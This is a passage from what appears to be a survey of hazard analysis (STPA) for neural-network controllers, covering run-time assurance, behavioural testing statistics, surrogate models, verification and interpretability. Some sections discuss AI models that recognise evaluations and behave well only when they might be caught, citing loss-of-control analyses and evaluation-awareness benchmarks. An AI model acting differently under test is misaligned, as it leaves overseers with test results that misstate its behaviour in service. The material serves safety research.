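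Standards bodies also accept evidence about a network's development in place of a written version of the rule it learned. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning introduces "learning assurance", in which a manufacturer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent them, and provides evidence that the trained model performs well on new data and tolerates disturbances. The guidance also calls for explanations of the model's outputs where people need them. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, similarly relies on safety requirements for the component, control over its data, and a reasoned argument that it meets those requirements.

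This evidence can support a claim that a dangerous action is rare under the defined conditions. It is weaker evidence about STPA's worst cases, because a test set can represent normal operation well and still omit the dangerous combination of conditions.

### Making the AI the thing under control

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, model a human as the controller and the AI as part of the process that the human controls. They leave automated AI controllers out of scope. They provide a table of prompts, similar in purpose to Harrington's templates, to help safety practitioners think of ways people could lose control of an AI system.

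With this arrangement, the control algorithm is the human's. One flaw in it is that a company depends so heavily on its AI system that nobody is willing to shut it down. Another is that people respond too slowly to a system that acts much faster than they do. The AI's learned rule enters the analysis only as something that the human's process model may represent incorrectly. For example, an operator may believe that the AI pursues a goal *X* when the training rewarded a slightly different goal, and the tests may not have distinguished the two. The operator may also believe that testing proved the AI trustworthy when the AI had recognised the tests and behaved well only during them.

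This is a sensible way to analyse an AI service with human supervisors, and many of the remedies don't require knowledge of the AI's internals. For example, a company can give someone clear authority to shut the system down and prepare for the disruption. However, deciding whether the operator's belief is wrong still requires finding out what the AI is pursuing. That information is now missing from the box below the controller instead of from the controller's own box.

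Barrett and colleagues also limit where that information could come from. Once a system is in operation, they expect its sensors to cover the AI's behaviour or the system around it, and they consider interpretability more appropriate during development. But in their own scenario, an AI behaves well while it is likely to be caught, so feedback about its behaviour would confirm the operator's mistake. They also list model updates and learning in service among the things that can make an operator's understanding out of date, and either could make findings from development out of date too. Practical concerns such as cost or delay may justify not inspecting a network while it is running, but the end of development alone does not.

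Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, make a similar choice on a larger scale. They analyse a generic AI company, where the controlled process is the company's internal use of its own models, including an agent that writes code. They apply STPA together with two related methods and find mainly organisational problems. For example, they find that companies' published safety frameworks include a controller with authority to expand the use of a model but none with authority to restrict it.

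Carlucci and colleagues list as one hazard that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities or degree of autonomy. The corresponding constraint requires a match "at all times", which a company can't ensure without measuring what the model can do. They present their analysis as a complement to such evaluations.

### Limiting the action without knowing the rule

Engineers may not need to know why a network would issue a dangerous command if another mechanism stops the command from taking effect. Run-time assurance is based on this principle. Hobbs and colleagues make the safety module independent of the network, so that engineers can design the network for performance and rely on the module for safety.

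*Monitor.* The module reads the positions and speeds of both aircraft, along with the command that the network wants to send.

*Safe set.* Engineers define the states from which the aircraft can still avoid breaking a limit. This is stricter than requiring it to be within the limit now, because an aircraft at a legal distance may be approaching too fast to stop in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wingman must stay 100 feet from the lead and can reduce its closing speed by at most 10 feet per second every second. Its safety margin is

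*h* = *d* − 100 − *v*²/20

where *d* is the distance in feet and *v* is the closing speed in feet per second. The last term is the distance that the wingman covers while slowing down. The safe set contains the states where *h* is zero or more. At a closing speed of 40 feet per second, the term is 80 feet, so a wingman that is 150 feet away is already outside the safe set although it has 50 feet to spare.

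*Switching condition.* The module intervenes when the aircraft nears the boundary of the safe set, or when the desired command would take it across. The filtering version in Have Leash doesn't switch the network off. It looks for the command *u* closest to the network's desired command *u*_des:

minimise ‖*u*_des − *u*‖², subject to *ḣ* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which the margin changes under the command, and *α*(*h*) is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and increases with it. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but it can't shrink at all once it reaches zero. In the example, if *α*(*h*) equals *h* and the wingman is at 200 feet, where the margin is 20 feet, the wingman must reduce its closing speed by at least 5 feet per second every second. If the network commands it to hold its speed, the module substitutes the minimum reduction.

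A *backup controller* must fly the aircraft safely when the network's command is unacceptable. With the filter, the corrected command serves as the backup. Other designs switch to a manoeuvre that engineers planned in advance. In Have Leash, the envelope protection monitor is a further layer of run-time assurance, and its backup is the safety pilot.

The tables in Hobbs and colleagues' appendix show how much of the safety case depends on the module. They list one cause for a network command that violates four safety constraints, and nine for a module command that violates the same four. They also list 5 requirements for the network's output and 16 for the module's. Concentrating on the module is a good use of the analysts' time, because engineers write its algorithm and can trace it through an unfamiliar situation. The paper has no flight results, so it can't show how often the module would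 have to intervene or whether it would succeed.

### What a limit requires

The same analysis includes a hazard that the module can't limit. If the wingman stays in the lead aircraft's jet wash, the turbulent air behind its engines, it may lose control. Hobbs and colleagues define a zone to avoid, which extends 50 feet around the lead's path over the past 60 seconds, but they call this an oversimplification. They leave jet wash out of the module's scope and make avoiding it a "soft" constraint, which training encourages but nothing enforces. They assign the safety pilot to watch for violations. Avoiding jet wash therefore depends partly on the network's learned behaviour, which the analysis doesn't describe.

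A limit also depends on accurate measurement. The network and the module receive the same reports of the lead aircraft's position, so if a report is wrong, the network may steer towards the lead and the module may approve the command. Hobbs and colleagues respond with checks for implausible values and with a pilot, whose view out of the window doesn't depend on the shared signal.

Finally, there has to be a safe alternative. Have Leash takes place in daylight and good weather, with preplanned manoeuvres, and if the module can't find a safe command, it alerts the pilot. An aircraft without a pilot would need a different fallback. The autobrake is a harder case because its backup, like an interlock, would have to know whether the aircraft has landed.

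When these conditions hold, the position is persuasive, because an analyst can write a requirement that prevents the collision without knowing why the network steered toward the lead aircraft. If the module intervened often, she would still want to know what caused the steering, because each intervention interferes with the network's task, and changing the module won't make the network better at it.

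### Controllers that act through language and code

Applying this approach to language models is harder, because many of their outputs have no physical quantity to measure. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) treats a machine-learning model as an unreliable component that engineers should build safeguards around. Its example is an assistant that recommends hiking trails using an online database. Instead of describing the language model's control algorithm, the paper states that the model may ignore instructions, invent information or make factual errors.

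Hong and colleagues identified 1,159 hazards, using a language model to generate suggestions, and merged them into 50. They designed safeguards for three of these, concerning personalisation, monitoring, and users' ability to withdraw consent. They then examined one control action in detail, which was data scientists changing the model or its instructions. The controller whose reasoning they explain is therefore a person, who in one scenario trusts a new version too readily.

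Their list also includes recommending trails in hazardous conditions, but they don't develop that hazard further. A program could provide a partial safeguard by comparing each recommendation with official closures and weather warnings before the user sees it. However, no database could confirm that a steep route suits a particular hiker, so the assumption of unreliability gives designers a reason to be careful but doesn't show which recommendations to distrust.

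*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) lists a language model as a controller in an analysis of AI-assisted tools for safety work. The hazards include a model call that leaves no record, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. These hazards lead mostly to constraints on the records and checks around the model.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise limits. It analyses an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change events and send emails. In the paper's example, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting, but its email to the other participants mentions the reason.

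Doshi and colleagues use an adapted STPA to derive requirements from losses such as this, then translate them into rules about tools and data. One rule forbids the agent to send an email containing information that should be kept from its recipient. Another requires the agent to email every participant immediately after an event is changed. A mechanism outside the agent would check each tool call before it took effect. It could block the call, allow it, or ask the user to confirm it, and could also require a call that the agent had omitted. Requiring an omitted call covers a case that the flight-test filter doesn't, since that filter can't make the network complete its task.

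Doshi and colleagues checked the rules in a formal model of the system. Without the rules, the checking program quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With them, it found none, though it explored only sequences of limited length. The enforcement mechanism was still a plan. Even a working version would depend on correct labels, because the rule can block private data only if the data is labeled private. Where the label is "unsure", the mechanism prompts the user, and they acknowledge that people stop paying attention when such prompts are frequent.

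The rules also can't cover every harmful use of a permitted tool. An email may go to the right people and contain no private data but give the wrong time. The agent may move a meeting the user would never have given up. A rule could protect meetings labeled "high priority", but if nobody has labeled the meeting, the outcome depends on how the agent judges importance.

When an agent writes code, the text of the program may not reveal what it will do when it runs, so engineers often limit the program's environment instead, for example by denying it access to the internet or to files outside one folder. These limits are measurable and worth having, but they don't prevent the agent from deleting the wrong file inside the folder or writing a subtle error into software that someone later installs elsewhere. Stopping the agent isn't always safe either. Interrupting it halfway through moving a company's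 database may leave the records in a worse state than finishing the move or never starting it.

Someone also has to decide what the limits should be. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) says it is an open question how developers should establish, approve and revise such requirements. Doshi and colleagues confine their proposal to agents with a narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent. The analyst of a general-purpose agent can still restrict its access to particular tools and data, but she needs evidence of what it is likely to do within those limits.

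## Behavioural testing: what actions reveal about the rule behind them

Running a network in chosen conditions and recording its actions is the most direct way to find out what it does. This behavioural testing needs no access to the weights, so it works on a supplier's closed model as well as on one trained in-house. *RL-STPA* (Steven Senczyszyn and colleagues, April 2026) builds a version of STPA around such testing, using experiments where an analyst would normally reason about the controller's algorithm.

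### A drone in the wind

The case study is a simulated delivery drone that has to fly through a forest and set down a package within half a metre of a target. A single network flies the whole mission using a laser rangefinder, GPS and motion sensors. It was trained by reinforcement learning over 20 million time steps.

The network has no separate avoidance module, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the mission instead of the controller. From successful flights they identified three subtasks: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They test each subtask separately. For obstacle avoidance, the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and must reach a point the same distance beyond it. A penalty function scores only how far the drone comes inside the minimum separation of 0.25 metres.

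The tester then repeats each test with disturbances. The method provides for a grid of disturbances, including noisy or delayed sensors, a partly blocked field of view, sluggish motors, wind and fog. The published results cover wind and the arrangement of the trees. Finally, the engineers use the failures to revise the reward function or the training conditions, then retrain the network and test it again. They repeat this cycle until the network meets the mission's requirements.

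With a single tree, the drone got past in every flight, both in still air and in wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90% of flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, provided that the obstacles don't vary in size.

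This contradicts their own definitions, which class any approach within 0.25 metres of an obstacle as a hazard. The drone came that close even with one tree and no wind, though such a flight could evidently still count as a success. At 4.5 metres per second, some flights failed outright.

Senczyszyn and colleagues also explain little about why the controller failed. They attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak around the three trees and either too weak or too strong in the wind. In STPA terms, this describes the unsafe action but not its cause. The network may have misjudged its distance from the tree, or judged it correctly but failed to allow for drift. None of the listed sensors measures wind directly, so missing feedback may also be a cause.

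They concede that they can find statistical correlations between conditions and failures but have only a limited causal understanding of the network's decisions. This slightly understates what they know about the wind. They set the wind themselves and kept the same tree, so the wind did cause the extra failures. They don't know how the wind led to the network's actions, though, and the remedy depends on that. They chose to add 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close, which makes sense if the network lacked practice. Retraining would have tested that diagnosis, but they leave its results for a later paper.

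### What twenty flights can show

The paper reports 20 flights for the tests without wind and for the test at 9 metres per second. Every rate it reports is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with 20 flights in every test.

If a controller fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, the tester can rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence. The number of failure-free trials she needs is therefore

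*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *n* = 20 the formula gives a *p* of about 14%. Twenty perfect flights are thus compatible with a drone that hits the tree about one time in seven. A similar calculation covers tests with some failures:

| Wind (m/s) | Success rate | Failures, if 20 flights | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 0 | 14% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 1 | 22% |
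| 9 | 55% | 9 | 65% |
| 18 | 40% | 12 | 78% |

The first three rows are statistically indistinguishable. The drop from 95% to 55% is real, since chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But nobody flew the drone between 4.5 and 9 metres per second, so the speed at which its performance collapses could be anywhere in that range.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 independent trials without a failure. That many trials are easy to run in a simulator, but the result applies only to the conditions she sampled. Three thousand flights past the same tree in still air are no evidence of how the controller handles a cluster of trees in a gust. If the flights all start from nearly the same position, they also amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

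Even with perfect sampling, testing would take too long to confirm the failure rates that regulators expect of critical aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

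Fixing faults as they appear does not make the method workable. Butler and Finelli took the records of six programs that had been debugged one fault at a time and extrapolated their improvement to the required level. By that extrapolation, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken at least 45,000 years. The retraining loop in *RL-STPA* also fixes faults as they are found, but retraining can alter behaviour that was safe before, so the flights that the old network passed are only weak evidence about the new one.

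Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. A controller that acts once a day, and whose decisions take a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.32 years of testing. An agent that approves one large payment a day acts just as rarely, but testing it would take longer because language models need more than a tenth of a second to respond and someone has to judge whether each decision was right. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that it is practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that testers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Establishing those levels is still useful for an analyst who wants to know whether a controller fails one time in ten or one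 time in a thousand.

### Fitting a readable rule to the network's choices

A tester can use the same recordings to describe the controller's rule, which a count of failures does not do. With enough pairs of situations and actions, the tester can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, and read that instead of the network, much as researchers in policy capturing fit an equation to a doctor's ratings. A popular choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that ends in an action. Each path through the tree plays the same role as a column in one of Leveson's AND/OR tables.

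*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for growing such trees. VIPER first records what the network does and fits a tree to the record. It then lets the tree act, and for every situation the tree reaches, it adds the network's choice of action to the record. This step supplies examples for situations that the network would have avoided but an imperfect tree reaches. VIPER fits another tree to the enlarged record, repeats the process many times, and keeps the best tree.

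Some mistakes matter more than others, so VIPER draws its examples in proportion to a weight:

weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the network's expected reward from situation *s* onward, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is its expected reward if it takes action *a* once and then carries on as usual. The weight is the expected reward lost by making the worst available move. In the video game Pong, the weight is small while the ball travels away from the paddle and large just before the ball gets past it.

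| Task | Size of tree | Reward: tree | Reward: network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| A toy version of Pong | 31 nodes | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated two-legged animal run | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |

These comparisons use total reward, averaged over complete runs. Bastani and colleagues do not report how often the tree and the network chose the same action, and total reward can fail completely to reflect that agreement. In an example constructed in the paper, one policy disagrees with the original at a single step and earns nothing, while another disagrees at almost every step and earns nearly the full reward.

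This is a serious limitation for hazard analysis, because the weighting makes the tree accurate where a mistake would reduce the reward, and some hazards don't reduce it. If a drone's reward ignored near misses, a surrogate could mispredict every near miss and still match the drone's score.

For the toy version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used an automatic solver to check whether the tree could ever lose. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and might miss. The original network did not have this fault, so an analyst who had taken the tree as a description of the network would have written a loss scenario for a failure that doesn't occur. Bastani and colleagues also note that they could not tell whether the network had other faults of its own.

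They intended the tree to replace the network, and the method is attractive for that purpose. They repaired the fault by adding one node at the top of the tree, then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. If engineers can deploy the tree, the analyst again has a written control algorithm, although perhaps not one she can follow. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always compute which conditions led a VIPER tree to an action, but that a person cannot work through a deep tree unaided.

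If the network still controls the system, the tree provides hypotheses to test on it, but covers only part of the controller. In Atari Pong, the network took images as input, while the tree took numbers such as the ball's position and speed. The tree therefore leaves out any error the network makes in locating the ball, which in STPA would be a process-model flaw.

### Learning a controller's states by questioning it

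VIPER's trees map the present situation alone to an action, so a finite automaton is a better surrogate when the order of events matters. It has a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them at each input.

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) builds an automaton from a system's responses to chosen input sequences. Suppose a lander's controller cuts the engines after two touchdown signals in a row. L* feeds in sequences of "signal" and "no signal" and records the response to each. The engines are still running after no signals and after one, but one more signal stops them only in the second case. The controller must therefore store the difference, so L* gives the two histories separate states. Once its table of responses has no gaps or contradictions, L* constructs a candidate automaton, which must be checked for an exact match with the controller. If the two differ, L* needs a sequence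 that shows the difference, which it uses to improve the candidate.

Nobody can answer that last question reliably for a neural network. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a partial substitute for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. They build a second automaton by grouping the network's internal states into a small number of clusters, then compare it with the one from L*. If the two disagree on a sequence, running the network on that sequence shows which is wrong. This method is not purely behavioural, because it uses the network's internal activity. Even if the automata agree, neither is guaranteed to match the network.

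Unlike VIPER's developers, Weiss and colleagues measured agreement response by response. They trained networks to recognise sequences generated by random ten-state automata with a three-letter alphabet, then compared each extracted automaton with its network on the training data and on 1,000 random sequences at each of several lengths. Average agreement was at least 99.8%, even for sequences of 1,000 letters. Extraction recovered exactly the intended automaton for 36 of the 54 networks in a larger set.

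Random sequences are a weak test when the interesting cases are rare, as hazards usually are. Weiss and colleagues trained networks to recognise text with properly nested brackets. When they searched for disagreements by random sampling alone, the resulting automata handled brackets nested only two or three deep. The search that used internal states reached a depth of eight and found an unbalanced sequence that one network wrongly accepted.

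Failed extractions are also informative. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses and correctly classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Extraction soon revealed that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds the method had still not produced a usable automaton, and a 134-state proposal did little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's rule was too complicated for any small automaton. The attempt exposed a flaw that the 42,000 examples had not revealed, but it left the analyst without a description of the rule.

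L* also needs a short list of possible inputs, so it suits the mode logic of an autopilot better than a stream of sensor readings or an agent's written instructions.

### Why several rules fit the same behaviour

The email network had a second rule available that passed every test. This problem is general, and its best-known example comes from the platform game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies to a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent often missed the coin and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

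"Get the coin" and "get to the end" require the same actions in every training level, so testing on more such levels cannot distinguish them. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports the same failure in an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels. If an agent completed 100,000 new levels of the same kind without a failure, the formula above would put its failure rate on such levels below about 3 in 100,000, but the result would be no evidence about a level with the coin in the middle.

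The moved coin rules out "get the coin" as a full description, but several others remain. The agent may head for the wall, or keep going right until something stops it. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the fault lies in the process model or the control algorithm. The agent may pursue the coin but wrongly take it to be at the end, or it may register the coin correctly and head for the end regardless. Both accounts explain why it runs past the coin. Removing the coin wouldn't help distinguish them, since both predict that the agent would still run to the end.

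The remedy doesn't depend on the answer. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became less likely the more often they placed the coin at random in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level then coped with coins anywhere in it. To use this fix, someone only has to suspect that the coin's position matters.

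STPA can supply suspicions of that kind. In most landings, an aircraft's weight comes onto its wheels at about the same time as they start to spin, and a network that controls the brakes could learn to rely on either cue. Tests on dry runways would not reveal which. The *STPA Handbook*'s scenario of hydroplaning wheels separates the cues, so it suggests a test that an engineer working only from flight records might never run. STPA cannot suggest such a test for a cue that nobody thought of.

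### Proofs that cover whole regions of inputs

Formal verification can cover untested inputs without anyone having to list them. Much of the research on verifying neural networks has used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. At intervals it advises a weak or strong turn left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. The original design looked up its advice in a table that takes more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification tool of that name. Engineers therefore trained networks to imitate the table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) puts the size of the replacement at about 3 megabytes.

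The replacement consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Each hidden unit is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero because its input is negative. Once a solver fixes which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check over an entire region of inputs. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns. Reluplex keeps the problem manageable by leaving units' states open and splitting the problem into cases only when necessary.

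An engineer can then ask, for example, whether the network ever reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and dead ahead. The solver returns a proof that it never does, an input for which it does, or no answer in the time available. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of the ACAS Xu inputs. The proofs rule out every wrong advisory in 125 of these regions and only particular wrong advisories in the other 52.

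A proof about a single decision predicts the controller's actions in new situations far better than ordinary testing does, but a collision results from a series of decisions and movements. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the full loop of advice and flight in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They found that the networks could fail to keep the aircraft apart even with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. An earlier study, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), did prove closed-loop safety, but only for two simplified systems that the researchers had designed themselves.

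Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors and perfect flying, so an STPA analyst can rule out bad feedback and poor execution and attribute the failure to the controller. Unlike most learned controllers, ACAS Xu also has a table that serves as its specification. The analyst can look up the same situations in the table to see whether the network departed from it or copied a weakness in it. Counterexamples and proofs show where the network goes wrong and where it doesn't, but they don't explain why it departed from the table.

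Scale is the other limit on verification. Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex on a Pong network with seven inputs to find how far a situation could change before the network's action changed. Four cases took between 12 and 649 seconds, and a fifth was unfinished after an hour. The same question about their decision tree took less than three seconds. Verification tools have improved since 2018, but in 2026 Senczyszyn and colleagues still describe exhaustive verification as intractable for applications like their drone. Language models are harder still to verify, and faster solvers won't fix this. A condition like "close and dead ahead" corresponds to a range of numbers, but nobody can mark out the region of inputs that contains every way of asking an agent to delete a file.

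### Controllers that recognise a test

Behavioural tests are informative only if the controller acts in the test as it would in service. Recent language models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

The newest measurement is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026), which used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The researchers asked 12 models questions about each transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. For each model, they then calculated how often a random evaluation transcript scored higher than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6.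 The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

These numbers come from models that had to answer the question. Li and colleagues did not measure how often a model considers the possibility unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. Their results also depended on details of the method. Among transcripts from real use, the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and all the judges found conversations written by Claude models the most natural.

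Most of the evidence that models recognise tests unprompted comes from what they write in their reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also cite work from Apollo Research in which similar reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 from capabilities training alone. If that is right, a developer can produce a test-aware model without intending to.

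Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe a continuing problem with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The May card for Claude Opus 4.8 mentions hints of it, with apparently modest effects on behaviour. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more than earlier models, and the card for Claude Mythos 5 adds that it is "not always verbalized". Counting a model's remarks about being tested therefore gives only a lower bound on how often it is aware. A fall in the count would not be reassuring, because later models may recognise tests more reliably and mention it less, as Zvi Mowshowitz predicts in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier card.

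A model that suspects it is being tested may act more carefully than it would in service because it expects someone to check, or more recklessly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In an AND/OR table, its rule has an extra row, "this looks like a test". If the model recognises every test, that row is true in all the tester's trials, just as the coin was always at the end of the level. Even 2,995 trials without a failure would then bound the failure rate only in situations that look like tests, and the rate in service could be quite different.

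Varying this row is harder than moving the coin in CoinRun, because the tester has to produce situations that the model takes for real. Li and colleagues found that current benchmarks do this poorly. On a group of them, three leading models answered "evaluation" more than 83% of the time on average. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. When Li and colleagues tried this, traces of the original model persisted even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, but a developer may not have these for a model that nobody has used yet.

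## Interpretability: reading the rule from inside the network

An analyst who has a network's weights can use its internal activity as well as its actions to infer its rule. She can record the activity of every unit while the network runs, and change that activity to see what the network does differently. With a closed model, she can only test it from outside.

Interpretability researchers use this access to show that a network has computed some variable, that its actions depend on the variable, and that a particular series of steps leads from the input to the action. Each of these is harder to show than the one before.

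### Reading a variable and testing whether it matters

A probe is a small classifier that reads one variable from a network's internal activity. The researcher records the activity *g* in many situations, labels each situation with the true value of the variable, and fits a set of weights *w*ₖ for each possible value *k*. The probe then calculates

score for *k* = *w*ₖ · *g*

and reports the value with the highest score. If the probe is right about new situations, and does much better than a similar classifier that reads only the network's raw input, the network has probably computed the variable itself.

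The network may still not use it. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained probes on a network that solves box-pushing puzzles. One probe predicted which way the player would leave each square of the board. It scored 72.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The researchers then edited the network's activity *h* just enough to raise the probe's score for a different direction to a chosen level *α*:

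*h*′ = *h* + *p* · max(0, *α* − *h*·*p*) / ‖*p*‖²

where *p* is the probe's weights for that direction. The player's move changed accordingly in only 7.1% of cases. A similar probe for the direction of the boxes scored 86.4, and editing the activity it read changed the move in 49.3% of cases. Someone who saw only the prediction scores would have taken both variables for part of the network's decision-making.

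An STPA analyst can use this kind of edit to test directly whether an unsafe action would disappear if the controller's process model were correct. If a probe on a brake controller reads "stopped" while the aircraft is still rolling, an engineer can overwrite the activity with the pattern for "moving" and see whether the brake command appears.

Circuit analysis tries to explain how the network arrives at "stopped" and how it gets from there to a command, which a probe and an edit don't reveal. It identifies the parts of the network involved and follows the weights that connect them. A traced circuit is the closest thing a network has to a written control algorithm. It usually also covers some of the interpretation of inputs, because the same chain of weights interprets the inputs and computes the command.

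### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

The most fully reconstructed algorithm of a learned controller is that of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to look ahead.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a network for such puzzles. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state forward from one move to the next. In the paper's tests, it solved 91.5% of medium-difficulty levels. It had no simulator of the game for trying out moves, yet it did better when given extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning internally.

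FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, trained the version that researchers have studied most closely. It has 1.29 million parameters, about 270 times as many as the small sensor-reading policy described earlier and far fewer than any modern language model. It trained for 2 billion moves on levels with four boxes. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

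In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another network of the same design and used probes to look for its plans. For each square, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network rerouted them when they ran into an obstacle. When the researchers held the player still for five moves, the plans came steadily closer to what the network eventually did.

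To test whether the network followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the probes' weights to its activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned, then counted how often it solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edit with random weights of about the same size.

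| Route the edit was meant to change | Success with probe weights, by layer | Success with random weights, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The random edits are a necessary check because they often succeeded too. Presumably, almost any disturbance on the short route can make the network take the only other route. The probe edits succeeded much more often, so the network's plans do guide its actions, at least on simple levels designed for the test.

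Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the player often walks in a circle before an irreversible push, a behavior called "pacing". The plan inside the network changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so they concluded that the network delays to compute for longer. Without knowing what happens inside the network, an engineer might see only wasted moves, train the pacing away, and end up with a network that pushes too soon.

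### How the network builds and chooses a plan

The probes showed that the network had a plan but not how it made one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then studied the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board. They found that many channels stand for a direction of movement. If the "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the network's plan includes pushing a box right from there.

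The network's first weights start the plan by activating a few squares next to boxes, targets and the player. Small grids of weights called kernels, which the network applies at every square, then extend the plan. One kernel adds activity in the "box right" channel to the next square to the right, so repeated use draws a line. Other kernels extend the plan backward from the targets. A further set passes activity from one direction to another, which lets the route turn. These turning kernels are weaker, so a route continues straight until something blocks it.

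Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops the route. The same kernels that extend a route also carry this negative activity back along it, so a dead end gradually cancels the steps that led to it and another route can replace them. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by making the negative values at a wall positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the same change prevented the cancellation in 85% of cases for channels that hold distant plans and in 49% for channels that hold imminent moves, where negative activity also has other uses.

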